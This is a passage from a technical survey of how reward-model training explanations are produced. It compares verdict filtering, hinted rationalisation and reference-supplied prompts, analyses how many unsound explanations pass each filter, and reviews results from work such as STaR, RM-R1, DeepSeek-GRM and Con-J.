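*Self-Taught Evaluators* replaces human preferences with constructed ones. The researchers took 20,582 instructions that people had given to chatbots and that a language model had classified as reasoning tasks. The open model Mixtral 8x22B answered each instruction, then wrote a closely related one with a different meaning and a good answer to the new instruction. This second answer served as the worse response to the original instruction.

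For the streaming problem, the modified instruction might ask how much Tim spends on streaming each month. "26 dollars" would then correctly answer the modified question but not the original one.

A judge model received the original instruction with both responses in random order and wrote 15 evaluations, each ending in a verdict. A program removed the evaluations that chose the wrong response and kept one of the rest at random. If all 15 were wrong, it dropped the example. The researchers trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the remaining evaluations and repeated the process. Mixtral was the judge in the first round, and each later round used the model trained in the previous one. Every round of training started from the original Llama model.

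Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. The same procedure reached at most 87.0% with about 10,000 human-labeled examples from HelpSteer2 instead. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2% in the Chat Hard category and from 69.2% to 91.5% in Safety, but only from 78.5% to 81.0% in Reasoning. Agreement with people on MT-Bench barely changed, from 77.8% to 78.9%. Chat Hard includes responses that subtly depart from the instruction, much like the constructed ones, so some of the gain there may come from training on this fault.

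How the worse response comes about also matters. When the researchers simply asked for a bad response, accuracy after training was 80.7%, compared with 83.8% for the modified instructions. Deliberately bad responses are perhaps too easy to spot. The researchers also tried labels of other origins:

| Training data | Origin of the label | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 75.4% |
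| Safety | People | 79.6% |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.3% |
| Coding | Construction | 79.4% |
| Reasoning | Construction | 83.5% |

All three kinds of label worked. The table can't show which is best, because the subject matter differs as well.

Anugraha and colleagues applied verdict filtering to a broader collection of 20,000 examples from 45 sources. Some examples require a score from 1 to 5, others a choice between two responses, and others a judgement of true or false. The labels came with the datasets, and where a dataset contained only right answers, the researchers added wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, wrote an explanation and a verdict for each example. About 14,000 verdicts matched the label.

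A 4-billion-parameter student trained on these 14,000 examples improved from 74.0% to 80.6% on RM-Bench, passing its teacher's 78.8%. The filter may have helped by removing many of the teacher's mistakes. The long reasoning was the most valuable part of the data. Without it, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 71.2% instead of 83.5%. The researchers also used their reward models to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. Its score on WildBench, a test of realistic user requests, rose from 15.7 to 23.5, about as much as with a 49-billion-parameter reward model.

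None of these methods showed the teacher the label. They differ in what happened afterwards:

| Method | Teacher | Origin of the label | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Six models of varying strength | People | None |
| Ankner and colleagues | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | The teacher | None |
| Yu and colleagues | The student's own starting model | People, answer checker | Average scores must favour the preferred response |
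| *Self-Taught Evaluators* | Mixtral, then the student | Construction | Verdict must match |
| Anugraha and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Existing datasets, some construction | Verdict must match |

### How many lucky guesses pass the filter

Suppose a teacher model compares 1,000 pairs of responses. In 400 pairs, it finds the deciding fault, explains it and chooses correctly. In the other 600, it finds nothing decisive, so it picks a response at random and makes up a reason. About 300 of these guesses will be right. Filtering out the wrong choices leaves about 700 explanations, of which about 300, or 43%, are made up.

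More generally, let $d$ be the share of cases in which the teacher finds the fault. The filter keeps all of these and half of the rest, so the unsound share of the kept explanations is

$$\frac{(1-d)/2}{d + (1-d)/2} = \frac{1-d}{1+d}$$

| Share of faults found ($d$) | Verdict accuracy before filtering | Unsound share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 25% |
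| 0.8 | 90% | 11% |

Verdict accuracy before filtering is $a = (1+d)/2$, so the unsound share also equals $(1-a)/a$, which can be roughly checked against measured rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy of 82% on HelpSteer3 implies an unsound share of 22%, and Wang and colleagues estimated 26% by critique matching. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs in the study by Kong and colleagues, which implies 36%, but the study's scores put the actual share at about 25%. In both cases, the formula gives only the right order of magnitude.

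It assumes that the labels are correct and that a teacher that finds the fault always explains it soundly and reaches the right verdict. It also assumes that a teacher that doesn't find the fault guesses evenly between two verdicts. This last assumption is the weakest. A teacher that checks a single solution and finds no error will probably accept it. If the solution is flawed, the filter then removes the explanation, which may be why the formula overestimates the share for GPT-5.5. With more possible verdicts, luck also matters less. If $g$ is the chance that a guess is right, the unsound share becomes

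$$\frac{(1-d)\,g}{d + (1-d)\,g}$$

For a random guess on a five-point scale, $g$ is 0.2, which lowers the unsound share from 43% to 23% for a teacher with $d = 0.4$.

Guesses can also be better than chance. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't express in their critiques. Such a teacher might favour the better response for an unstated reason and then give a false one. If its guesses are right 80% of the time, verdict accuracy rises from 70% to 88%, but the unsound share also rises, from 43% to 55%.

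By the same calculation, if a stronger teacher or longer reasoning raises $d$ from 0.4 to 0.8, the unsound share falls from 43% to 11%. If the change only improves the guesses, more unsound explanations pass the filter. Verdict accuracy rises in both cases, so developers can't use it to tell which has happened.

Sampling several judgements per pair can raise the share of unsound explanations in the training set. Suppose the teacher never finds the fault in 600 of the 1,000 pairs, however often it tries. With 15 even guesses per pair, the chance that all are wrong is 1 in 32,768. If the developers keep one correct sample from each pair, as *Self-Taught Evaluators* does, practically all 600 pairs enter the training set with a made-up reason, and the unsound share rises from 43% to 60%. If the teacher instead has a 40% chance of finding the fault in every attempt at every pair, the share stays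 at 43%. Extra samples then keep more pairs in the training set, but a randomly chosen correct sample is no more likely to be sound.

Samples are more useful as a test of consistency. If developers keep a pair only when at least 13 of the 15 verdicts are right, a teacher that guesses gets a pair through only 0.4% of the time. In the example with 600 unsolvable pairs, less than 1% of the kept explanations would be unsound. This works only if the guesses are independent. A teacher that always favours the longer response will give the same verdict 15 times, so its explanation passes whenever the longer response is the better one.

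Some recent work compares the explanations themselves. *ReflectRM* (2026) includes a prompt for judging which of two critiques of the same pair of responses is more insightful, accurate, fair and well reasoned. This comparison can distinguish between critiques with the same verdict, but the model making it may overlook the same fault that the teacher did.

Li and colleagues avoid this weakness with critique matching. GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback into a checklist, and each item can match at most one claim in a critique. If the earlier critique with an F1 of 0.57 repeated a matching point three more times, its F1 would fall to 0.40. The method therefore penalises the repetition that Wang and colleagues had to suppress with a special rule, but it needs human feedback for every example.

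### Hard cases drop out

Filtering also changes the mix of problems. Suppose the teacher writes one explanation for each of 1,000 pairs, half of them easy, with $d = 0.8$, and half hard, with $d = 0.1$.

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 500 | 500 |
| Kept, with a sound explanation | 400 | 50 |
| Kept, with an unsound explanation | 50 | 225 |
| Dropped | 50 | 225 |

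The share of hard pairs falls from 50% to 38%. The shift is much larger among sound explanations, where those for easy pairs outnumber those for hard pairs eight to one. The student therefore gets very few good examples of what is hard for the teacher.

Anugraha and colleagues' data show signs of this tilt. After the verdict filter removed about 6,000 of the 20,000 examples, they had Qwen3-4B, a small model, judge each remaining example five times without written reasoning. It was right all five times on about 10,000 of the 14,000. Most of these examples are probably easy, though some may not be, because a model that repeats the same guess will sometimes be right five times by luck.

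The researchers removed these 10,000 easy examples to create a harder training set of 4,000. The same 14-billion-parameter starting model, trained with the same efficient method, scored 90.2% on RewardBench with the full set and 89.3% with the smaller one, so the easy examples evidently added little.

Removing the easy pairs doesn't bring back the hard cases that the verdict filter dropped, and it may raise the proportion of lucky guesses. In the example above, 82% of the explanations kept for hard pairs give false or irrelevant reasons for a correct verdict, compared with 11% for easy pairs, so a training set of only hard pairs would consist mostly of unsound explanations.

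Repeated rounds of training recover some hard cases. *Self-Taught Evaluators* predicts that the training set will grow from round to round, because a better judge reaches the right verdict on more examples. With 15 attempts per example, even a judge guessing with even odds would almost never fail every time, so the examples that still drop out are probably ones the judge consistently gets wrong. More attempts are unlikely to help with these, so some developers tell the teacher the correct verdict and ask again.

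## Supplying the correct verdict and asking for the reasons

Telling a model the answer and asking for the reasons began as a way to train models that answer questions. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set. A program kept the explanations that ended in the right answer. When GPT-J got a question wrong, the researchers put the right answer in the prompt and asked again. They then deleted the answer from the prompt and trained the model on both sets of explanations, as if it had reached every answer unaided. They repeated the cycle with the trained model until accuracy stopped improving.

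In one of their example prompts, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as the correct option out of five. The sample explanation is that the answer must be somewhere to put groceries before paying, and the cart fits best. The model therefore gets the answer in advance, along with a pattern for arguing towards it. The researchers call this step rationalisation.

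Without the correct answer as a hint, the model learns only from questions it can already answer, and it stops improving once it solves no new ones. Hints raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, which has everyday multiple-choice questions, but only from 10.1% to 10.7% on GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems. Explanations written with hints covered just 0.5% of GSM8K, although GPT-J failed on most of the problems. Presumably it could seldom write a calculation that reached the right number, even with that number in the prompt.

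A reward model can easily reach the correct verdict without sound reasoning, since any text can end in "A is better". Zelikman and colleagues warn that tasks with a high chance of a lucky guess, such as yes-or-no decisions, yield many poor explanations, and they leave open how to filter these out. Choosing the better of two responses, as many reward models do, is such a task.

### From answers to verdicts

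In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) took an ordinary judgement prompt for comparing two responses, removed the instructions for stating a verdict, and added a one-line request to explain why response A is better than response B, or the reverse, depending on the label. The student then learned to write the explanation followed by the known label.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) supplied the correct verdict only for pairs of responses that their first teacher had misjudged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged every pair first, and about 25% of its explanations reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat tasks. OpenAI's o3 then wrote corrected explanations for those pairs, using the original prompt, the failed explanation and the correct answer. About three quarters of the training explanations were therefore written without the correct verdict and one quarter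 with it. This procedure appears in the appendix, although the researchers also describe their teacher simply as justifying the preferred response. They used Claude first because it did better on easy tasks and paid more attention to safety, while o3 did better on hard tasks but put too much weight on helpfulness.

A 32-billion-parameter student trained on slightly fewer than 9,000 of these examples averaged 79.2% on three benchmarks, compared with 76.6% for a student trained on the same examples with labels only. Most of the difference came from RMB, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, where accuracy rose from 66.9% to 72.0%. The explanations evidently helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quarter that were written with the correct verdict supplied.

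The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' finding that 44% of the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. Hinted explanations may have contributed to the flaws, but so may the subsequent reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct verdicts regardless of its reasons.

### How the hint changes the sampling

Let $x$ be the material to evaluate, $y$ the correct verdict and $r$ an explanation. Under a judgement prompt, the teacher writes $r$ with probability $p(r \mid x)$ and then reaches the correct verdict with probability $p(y \mid x, r)$. Verdict filtering keeps the explanations that end in $y$. By Bayes' rule, these follow the distribution

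$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}, \qquad p(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, r)$$

The denominator is the teacher's success rate on this problem. Filtering changes how often each explanation appears, but it can't add any that the teacher would never write unaided, because $p(r \mid x, y)$ is zero whenever $p(r \mid x)$ is zero.

When the prompt includes the verdict $y$, the teacher's explanations follow a different distribution, $q(r \mid x, y)$. Zelikman and colleagues also write this one as $p(r \mid x, y)$, but the two are equal only if the teacher reweights the explanations it would have written without the verdict, exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and nothing guarantees that a language model does this. $q$ may favour explanations that the teacher would practically never reach by itself. Some of these will be correct reasons that it overlooks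 when it has to judge for itself, and others will be faults it invents only because it was told to find one.

The hint greatly reduces the sampling needed. If the teacher succeeds on a problem 2% of the time, it needs 1/0.02 = 50 attempts on average to produce one explanation that passes the filter, and there is a 36% chance that 50 attempts produce none. With the hint, one attempt is usually enough. For 20,000 such problems, the hint reduces the expected number of explanations generated from a million to about 20,000.

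Zelikman and colleagues also tried to get correct answers to the hard questions without hints, by making the sampling more random. The model then more often reached correct answers through wrong reasoning, and training on these gave worse results than the basic method, which used neither hints nor extra randomness.

This saving may have a drawback. Suppose that without the hint, a teacher accepts the streaming solution in 98% of its attempts, finds the uncounted service in 1.5%, and rejects the solution for an invented reason, such as the discount on Netflix, in 0.5%. With the hint, suppose it finds the real error in 40% of its attempts and invents one in the other 60%.

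| Explanation | Judgement prompt | Judgement prompt after filtering | Verdict-supplied prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the solution | 98% | – | – |
| Finds the real error | 1.5% | 75% | 40% |
| Invents an error | 0.5% | 25% | 60% |
| Attempts per sound explanation | 67 | 67 | 2.5 |

In this example, the hint makes sound explanations about 27 times cheaper, but they make up a much smaller share of the training set. The last column is an assumption, and the real figures could be better. If the hint made the teacher recheck each line and find the real error 90% of the time, the hinted set would be both cheaper and sounder than the filtered one. We can't tell which would happen from the teacher's unaided judgements, because $p$ doesn't determine $q$.

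In reinforcement learning terms, hinted explanations are off-policy, meaning they come from a different distribution than the one the training is meant to improve. The standard correction gives each explanation the weight $p(r \mid x, y)/q(r \mid x, y)$. In the example, explanations that cite the real error would get a weight of 1.9 and those that cite the invented one a weight of 0.4, which restores the proportions of 75% to 25%. *STaR* does not use these weights. They would also remove much of the benefit of hints, because a correct explanation that the teacher never writes without the hint would get a weight of zero.

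Removing the hint from the student's input creates another difficulty. Averaged over the teacher's explanations, the explanation part of the student's training loss is

$$-\sum_{r} q(r \mid x, y)\,\log p_\theta(r \mid x)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the student's distribution. This loss is lowest when $p_\theta(r \mid x)$ equals $q(r \mid x, y)$, that is, when the student writes from $x$ alone what the teacher wrote from $x$ and $y$. For a new problem, nobody supplies $y$, so the student has to work it out while it writes.

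How well it can do this depends on where the explanation states its verdict. A reply to the request "explain why response A is better" might naturally open with "Response A is better because", and a student that imitates this opening is committed to a verdict before it has done any analysis. The grocery-cart example avoids this by working through the requirement before naming the answer. A judgement prompt can also produce explanations that open with the conclusion, but its wording doesn't encourage them in the same way.

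### Why the verdict filter loses its force

When the teacher has to judge for itself, a correct verdict is some evidence that it found the deciding fault. A match shows little more than that the teacher followed instructions if the prompt already contains the verdict. A teacher that finds no fault can make up a reason and still match the verdict nearly every time.

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the teacher finds the deciding fault in 400. Filtering its judgements keeps 700 explanations, of which 300 are made up. If supplying the verdict doesn't help the teacher find more faults, it yields 1,000 explanations, of which 600 are made up. The 300 explanations it adds compared with filtering are therefore all made up.

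Of course, the hint may well help. Let $d$ be the share of faults that the teacher finds without it and $d'$ the share it finds with it. The unsound share is $(1-d)/(1+d)$ for filtered judgements and $1-d'$ for hinted explanations that all pass. The hinted set is at least as sound when

$$d' \ge \frac{2d}{1+d}$$

| Faults found without the hint ($d$) | Unsound share after filtering | Faults the teacher must find with the hint to match it |
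|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 43% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 89% |

On hard pairs, a hint doesn't have to help much to improve on the filter, because most explanations that pass the filter reach the correct verdict by luck. The hint has less room for improvement on easy pairs, which is a reason to use hints only after the teacher has failed, as *STaR* and *RM-R1* do. This calculation relies on the same assumptions as the earlier one.

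The filter also removes many mislabeled pairs, because a good teacher disagrees with the wrong label and its explanation fails the check. This benefit disappears when the teacher is given the label as a hint. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the teacher judges 80% of all pairs correctly. Verdict filtering then keeps about 760 explanations for correctly labeled pairs and 10 for mislabeled ones, so 1.3% of the kept explanations defend a wrong label. A teacher that follows its hints defends all 50 wrong labels, which is 5% of the data. This is a practical problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, relabeled part of one of their preference datasets because of its quality.

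Checking the teacher's verdict against the supplied one can still catch some errors when the verdict is derived from several separate judgements. For example, a teacher that scores every response from 1 to 10 may give another response the same score as the one it was told is best. But this only tests whether the scores agree with the supplied verdict, and an invented reason can produce the right scores as easily as a true one.

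### DeepSeek-GRM: a small gain from imitation

Liu and colleagues tested what hinted explanations contribute to DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model that writes its own evaluation criteria, critiques the responses and gives each a score. The teacher was DeepSeek-V2.5, an open model from the same company, and the student was Google's Gemma-2-27B.

The teacher judged each set of responses three times without being told which was best. The researchers discarded attempts whose scores contradicted the label, and dropped the whole problem as too easy if all three attempts were right. Because the teacher seldom or never succeeded on some problems, the researchers also sampled one explanation per problem with the best response named in the prompt, and kept it if its scores agreed with the label. For HelpSteer2 problems, the prompt also included how strongly people had preferred the better response.

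The student learned to imitate the surviving explanations and also trained on a large set of general instructions. The researchers then repeated this stage without one or both kinds of explanation. PPE, one of their benchmarks, has one part with people's preferences and another with tasks whose answers a program can check.

| Explanations in the training data | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, checkable tasks | RMB | Overall, as printed |
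|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement and hinted | 84.5 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.8 |
| Judgement only | 83.0 | 63.8 | 58.2 | 65.8 | 68.0 |
| Hinted only | 82.5 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| Neither | 81.5 | 61.8 | 57.8 | 63.1 | 66.1 |

Hinted explanations help, both alone and when added to the others. Liu and colleagues conclude from the overall scores that judgement explanations seem more important. They noticed shortcuts in some hinted critiques, especially for reasoning tasks, and suspect that these are the reason. In the streaming problem, for example, a critique might declare 42 wrong and give the solution a low score without recalculating the bundle.

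The evidence for this ranking is thin, because the differences in score are small enough that they could easily come from chance. The four scores in the "judgement only" row average 67.7, not the printed 68.0. The other rows match their printed averages to within rounding. With the corrected figure, the advantage of judgement explanations over hinted ones shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.3. On the checkable tasks, where shortcuts should do the most damage, the student trained on hinted explanations scored 0.4 points higher.

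The two sets also cover different problems. The judgement set leaves out problems that the teacher always got right or always got wrong, while the hinted set can include them. A difference between the rows may therefore reflect the choice of problems as much as the quality of the reasons.

The explanations mattered less after reinforcement learning on the verdict. The student then scored 69.9 with both kinds of explanation and 68.7 without either, a gap of 1.2 points, down from 2.7.

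### Con-J: a large gain from right and wrong hints

Hints mattered far more for Con-J, a generative reward model. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained it on data it generated itself, so the teacher and the student both started as Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The model compared pairs of answers from three human-labeled datasets covering creative writing, mathematics and code.

For each pair of answers, the model wrote eight judgements without a hint. The researchers paired judgements that reached the right verdict with ones that did not, forming up to four pairs. They then prompted the model twice more, once with the correct verdict and once with the false claim that the worse answer was better, and asked it to explain why each time. These two explanations formed another pair.

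If the model didn't return its output in the required format, the researchers asked for only the rationale and inserted it into a template that already contained the verdict. Checking the verdict couldn't filter out any of these outputs, because the verdict came from the template.

The student learned from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to prefer one text over another. Let $j^+$ be the judgement with the right verdict, $j^-$ the other one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ a frozen copy of the original. The loss for a prompt $x$ is

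$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\eta \log \frac{\pi(j^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(j^+ \mid x)} - \eta \log \frac{\pi(j^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(j^- \mid x)}\right)$$

This loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss of a scalar reward model, but it replaces the scores with the amounts by which training has made each judgement more or less likely, multiplied by a constant $\eta$. The prompt $x$ contains no hint, so the model learns to favour the correct judgement when given only the question and the two answers.

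| Training | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Full method | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Without hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Imitating correct judgements only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |

Removing the hints lowered Con-J's score by 11.1 points in creative writing, 7.6 in mathematics and 1.9 in code. The researchers mark the first two differences as statistically significant, but not the third. A scalar reward model trained on the same labels scored 69.4%, 84.8% and 69.4%. Con-J scored higher than this model in all three subjects with hints, but lower in all three without them.

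### Why the two results differ

The contrast with DeepSeek-GRM probably has more to do with how the hinted explanations are used than with their quality. DPO needs a right and a wrong judgement of the same pair of answers, and eight unaided attempts often fail to supply both. If the model chooses correctly with a probability of 90% each time, and the attempts are independent, all eight will be right for 43% of such pairs, and DPO can't use them. It also can't use the pairs that the model consistently gets wrong, from which the model has the most to learn. Two opposite hints produce both judgements for practically every pair.

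Wrong hints also produce plausible explanations for the wrong answer, and training on these as negative examples makes the model less likely to make similar mistakes. DeepSeek-GRM's first stage had no negative examples, and its student imitated everything that passed the filter, including any shortcuts.

In Con-J, a shortcut may do less harm, because the judgements written from the right and wrong hints probably share many habits. If both open with the conclusion and praise the chosen answer in general terms, the loss does little to reinforce that style. The two texts differ mainly in which answer they favour and why. This explanation is an inference from the loss, and these experiments did not test it directly. It fits the last row of the table, where imitating correct judgements improved the untrained model by less than two points in every subject.

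The comparison without hints removes the right hints, the wrong hints and all the pairs of answers that could be covered only with hints. It therefore shows that the three are useful together, but not that explanations written to fit a correct hint are better training data than filtered judgements.

### A third comparison, with a warning about new tasks

Mahan and colleagues come closer to that comparison. They trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: one to imitate its own filtered judgements, one to imitate explanations from the verdict-supplied prompt, and one using DPO on its own right and wrong judgements, without hints. They trained each version separately on UltraFeedback, which contains general instructions, and UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. They tested each model on new examples from its training dataset and on RewardBench, whose tasks come from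 elsewhere. The figures are percentages after three rounds of training, using a vote over 32 explanations from the model.

| Training | UltraFeedback | RewardBench after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract | RewardBench after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating filtered judgements | 67.4 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 72.0 |
| Imitating hinted explanations | 73.2 | 69.5 | 90.8 | 58.2 |
| DPO on right and wrong judgements | 73.6 | 82.6 | 90.2 | 79.2 |

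On familiar material, hinted explanations beat filtered judgements by 6 to 11 points, probably in part because the hinted set kept the pairs that the filter dropped. Before training, the model chose correctly on about two thirds of the UltraFeedback pairs, so the filter dropped roughly a third of the data, including all the pairs that would have corrected the model's mistakes.

On RewardBench the order reverses, by 8 to 14 points. The model trained on hinted UltraInteract explanations fell with every round and ended at 58.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the hinted explanations differ too much from what the model would write itself, so it learns to reproduce them for familiar problems but writes something else on unfamiliar ones, and its verdicts become less accurate.

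Another of their experiments, which used no hints, supports this suspicion. They trained the same student for one round on GPT-4's filtered judgements, and it scored 69.6% on RewardBench, compared with 77.3% after one round on its own judgements. Two further rounds on its own judgements brought it up to 78.3%. Explanations in an unfamiliar style can evidently hurt a student even when the model writing them reached its own verdict, so the poor results with hinted explanations need not come from backward reasoning.

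The difference in learning rates may also explain the results. The paper's list of training settings appears to give the hinted run a learning rate of 0.00002, twenty times that of the run on filtered judgements. A higher learning rate changes the model more with every step, which could by itself produce the pattern in the table, where the hinted run fits its training data more closely but does worse elsewhere. Until someone repeats the comparison with equal settings, the comparison is weak evidence against hints.

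The DPO row is more informative because, without any hints, DPO matched the hinted explanations on familiar material and beat everything else on RewardBench. If a model already produces both right and wrong judgements on most pairs, training it to prefer the right ones may bring most of the benefit that hints brought to Con-J.

### Better reasons, but a looser connection to the verdict

All three comparisons measure the trained reward model's verdicts. They can't show whether the hinted explanations were true, because even a false explanation comes with the correct label, and the model may learn from the label alone.

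Ye, Li and colleagues examined Con-J's rationales after training. They took five versions of the model, trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 contrasting pairs, and had GPT-4o rate each rationale from 1 to 5 for correctness and from 1 to 3 for consistency with the verdict. With more training, verdict accuracy rose and the rationales became more correct but less consistent with the verdicts. The researchers suspect this happens because the labels supervise only the verdict, so it improves faster than the rationale.

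Both trends come with reservations. The researchers left out every question on which GPT-4o's own verdict contradicted the label. When GPT-4o judged the datasets on its own, it agreed with the labels on 55.6% of the creative-writing pairs, 74.8% of the mathematics pairs and 68.1% of the code pairs, so this exclusion may have removed a large share of the questions, probably the hardest ones. The consistency rating is also narrower than its name suggests. GPT-4o judged whether the emotional tone of the reasons matched the verdict, and a rationale can praise the chosen answer warmly without giving a decisive reason for choosing it.

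In another test, the researchers gave Con-J's rationales to the untrained model and asked it to judge the same answers. Its accuracy rose, and rationales from better-trained versions of Con-J raised it more. But most rationales make clear which answer they favour, and Jiang and colleagues showed with *RORA* that an explanation can help a second model just by revealing the answer. The improvement may therefore largely reflect Con-J's better verdicts.

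Stronger evidence that the rationales matter comes from an experiment with deliberately biased data. The researchers rewrote some mathematics answers so that the correct one always had a certain style, or was always more verbose, then reversed this pattern in the test. Once the bias affected more than about a fifth to a third of the training data, a version of Con-J trained without rationales did significantly worse than the normal one. On ordinary test questions, the two versions performed about equally. Writing rationales seems to have made the model rely less on a misleading surface feature, whether or not every rationale was sound.

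A correct verdict can come with reasons that do not support it, as one of the printed examples shows. Soldiers laying a 2,000-metre line average 350 metres a day for the first three days, and the problem is to find how much they must lay on each of the remaining two. One answer subtracts 1,050 from 2,000 and divides the remaining 950 by two to get 475 metres. The other puts the remainder at 1,400 and gets 700. Con-J correctly prefers 475, but its rationale describes the answer of 700 as straightforward and accurate, and the answer of 475 as slightly simplified in expression, with a correct result.

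GPT-4o gave this rationale 2 out of 5 for correctness and the lowest mark for consistency. The rationale omits the subtraction that separates the two answers, whereas a worked solution would have shown 950 alongside 1,400. A teacher given the correct verdict in its prompt could write the same text without doing the subtraction.

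## Supplying a reference solution or other task knowledge

A reference-supplied prompt includes a worked solution or other knowledge about the task, but the teacher still decides the verdict. For the problem of the 2,000-metre line, a worked solution would have shown the teacher the missing subtraction.

### What the teacher still has to decide

Developers can supply several kinds of knowledge, and each leaves a different part of the work undone.

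| Supplied | What becomes easy | What the teacher still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Checking whether a solution ends in the right answer | Where and why a wrong solution fails |
| Worked solution | Checking intermediate results too | Whether a step that differs from the reference is wrong or only different |
| Grading criteria | Knowing what counts as a fault | Whether the response has that fault |
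| Reference actions | Knowing what an agent had to do | Whether a different action did any harm |

In the streaming problem, the final answer of 34 dollars shows that 42 is wrong but doesn't help locate the error, so it is almost the same as a hint. (AURORA, a method for training process reward models, uses reference answers to label steps.) The worked solution also shows that the bundle costs 16 dollars, where the solution under review has 8. Grading criteria reveal much less about a particular response. A teacher told to penalise uncounted items still has to notice that one is missing.

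Verdict filtering therefore keeps some of its force, depending on how easily the teacher can read the verdict off the reference. As before, let $d$ be the share of cases in which the teacher finds the deciding fault, and $g$ the chance that it reaches the right verdict when it doesn't. The unsound share of the kept explanations is

$$\frac{(1-d)\,g}{d + (1-d)\,g}$$

$g$ is 0.5 for a teacher that guesses between two verdicts and 1 for a teacher whose prompt contains the verdict. With a reference solution, $g$ is somewhere in between. For example, if a teacher that has found no fault compares the final answers half the time and guesses otherwise, $g$ is 0.75.

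| Prompt | $g$ | Unsound share if $d = 0.4$ | If $d = 0.5$ | If $d = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 0.5 | 43% | 33% | 18% |
| Reference-supplied | 0.75 | 53% | 43% | 24% |
| Verdict-supplied | 1 | 60% | 50% | 30% |

In this example, the reference solution must raise the share of faults found from 40% to 50% to match the judgement prompt, and any further increase makes the training set sounder. A hint would have to raise the share to 57%. Proofs have no final answer to compare, so $g$ may stay close to 0.5, and then almost any improvement in finding faults helps.

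### Step checks written with a solution in view

Zhang and colleagues built their training data this way in 2024. They had considered a judgement prompt with verdict filtering, but found that the explanations that passed the filter were often poor, because a guessed verdict can be correct by luck.

The researchers started from about 7,200 grade-school word problems in GSM8K. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 50 solutions to each problem, from which the researchers sampled up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect ones. The same model then graded them. Its prompt contained the problem, the solution to grade and another solution under the heading "Expected Answer". The model had to use the expected answer to find any wrong step and finish with Yes or No. Any model-written solution that reached the right number could serve as the reference, so the reference could contain faulty reasoning.

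The researchers discarded explanations whose verdict contradicted an automatic answer checker. They also kept a solution only if more than half of its explanations agreed with the checker. This majority rule removes solutions that the checker has probably misjudged, along with some that reach the right number by invalid reasoning. It works only because the teacher's prompt doesn't include the checker's verdict, so its explanations can disagree with the checker.

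Before training the student, the researchers removed the reference from the input. The words "Expected Answer" remained in the explanations, however, and the trained student writes its own expected result for each step. In one example, a quiz has 60 questions, 24 of them easy. Aries gets 18 of the easy ones right and half of the remaining 36. The solution adds only 9 for these and arrives at 27. The student writes that half of 36 is 18, marks the step as wrong and corrects the total to 36.

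The student has apparently learned to produce the reference that its teacher was given. If so, its checks should become less reliable on problems it can't solve. This fits another example, in which a solution to a high-school problem simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, when the constant should be −13. The student, which had trained only on grade-school mathematics, wrote a check that found the mistake. But its 32 checks were far from unanimous, with an average probability for Yes of 0.438, compared with 0.0015 for the streaming solution.

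Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the GSM8K test problems with a single attempt, and 93.4% when a 9-billion-parameter student trained with the full method chose among its solutions. On MATH, whose problems are much harder than the training problems, accuracy rose from 28% to 44.6%. The student needed 5 candidate solutions there to match a scalar reward model choosing among 32. It beat the scalar model by 0.5 points in elementary mathematics and 3.5 in abstract algebra.

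The students also judged GSM8K solutions better than their teacher, Gemini 1.0 Pro, did without a reference. Even the 2-billion-parameter student outperformed it with the same number of votes. A developer who tested the teacher only by prompting it to judge solutions would have underestimated the quality of the training data it could write.

These results reflect the whole method, including the training and the repeated votes. In a separate comparison that isolated the effect of the reference solution, explanations written with a reference led to significantly better verification than explanations written without one. Training on several explanations per solution also improved both classification of solutions and Best-of-N. The researchers suspect that individual explanations contain errors and that variety keeps the student from overfitting to any one of them. Variety would help only with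 errors that differ between explanations.

For two simple word tasks, a program could write complete and correct checks, so no teacher was needed. To check an alphabetical list, for example, it compares each pair of neighbouring words. A student trained on these checks for lists of up to four words raised Best-of-N accuracy on longer lists from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect judge would achieve with the same candidates.

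### Contrasting an attempt with a correct solution

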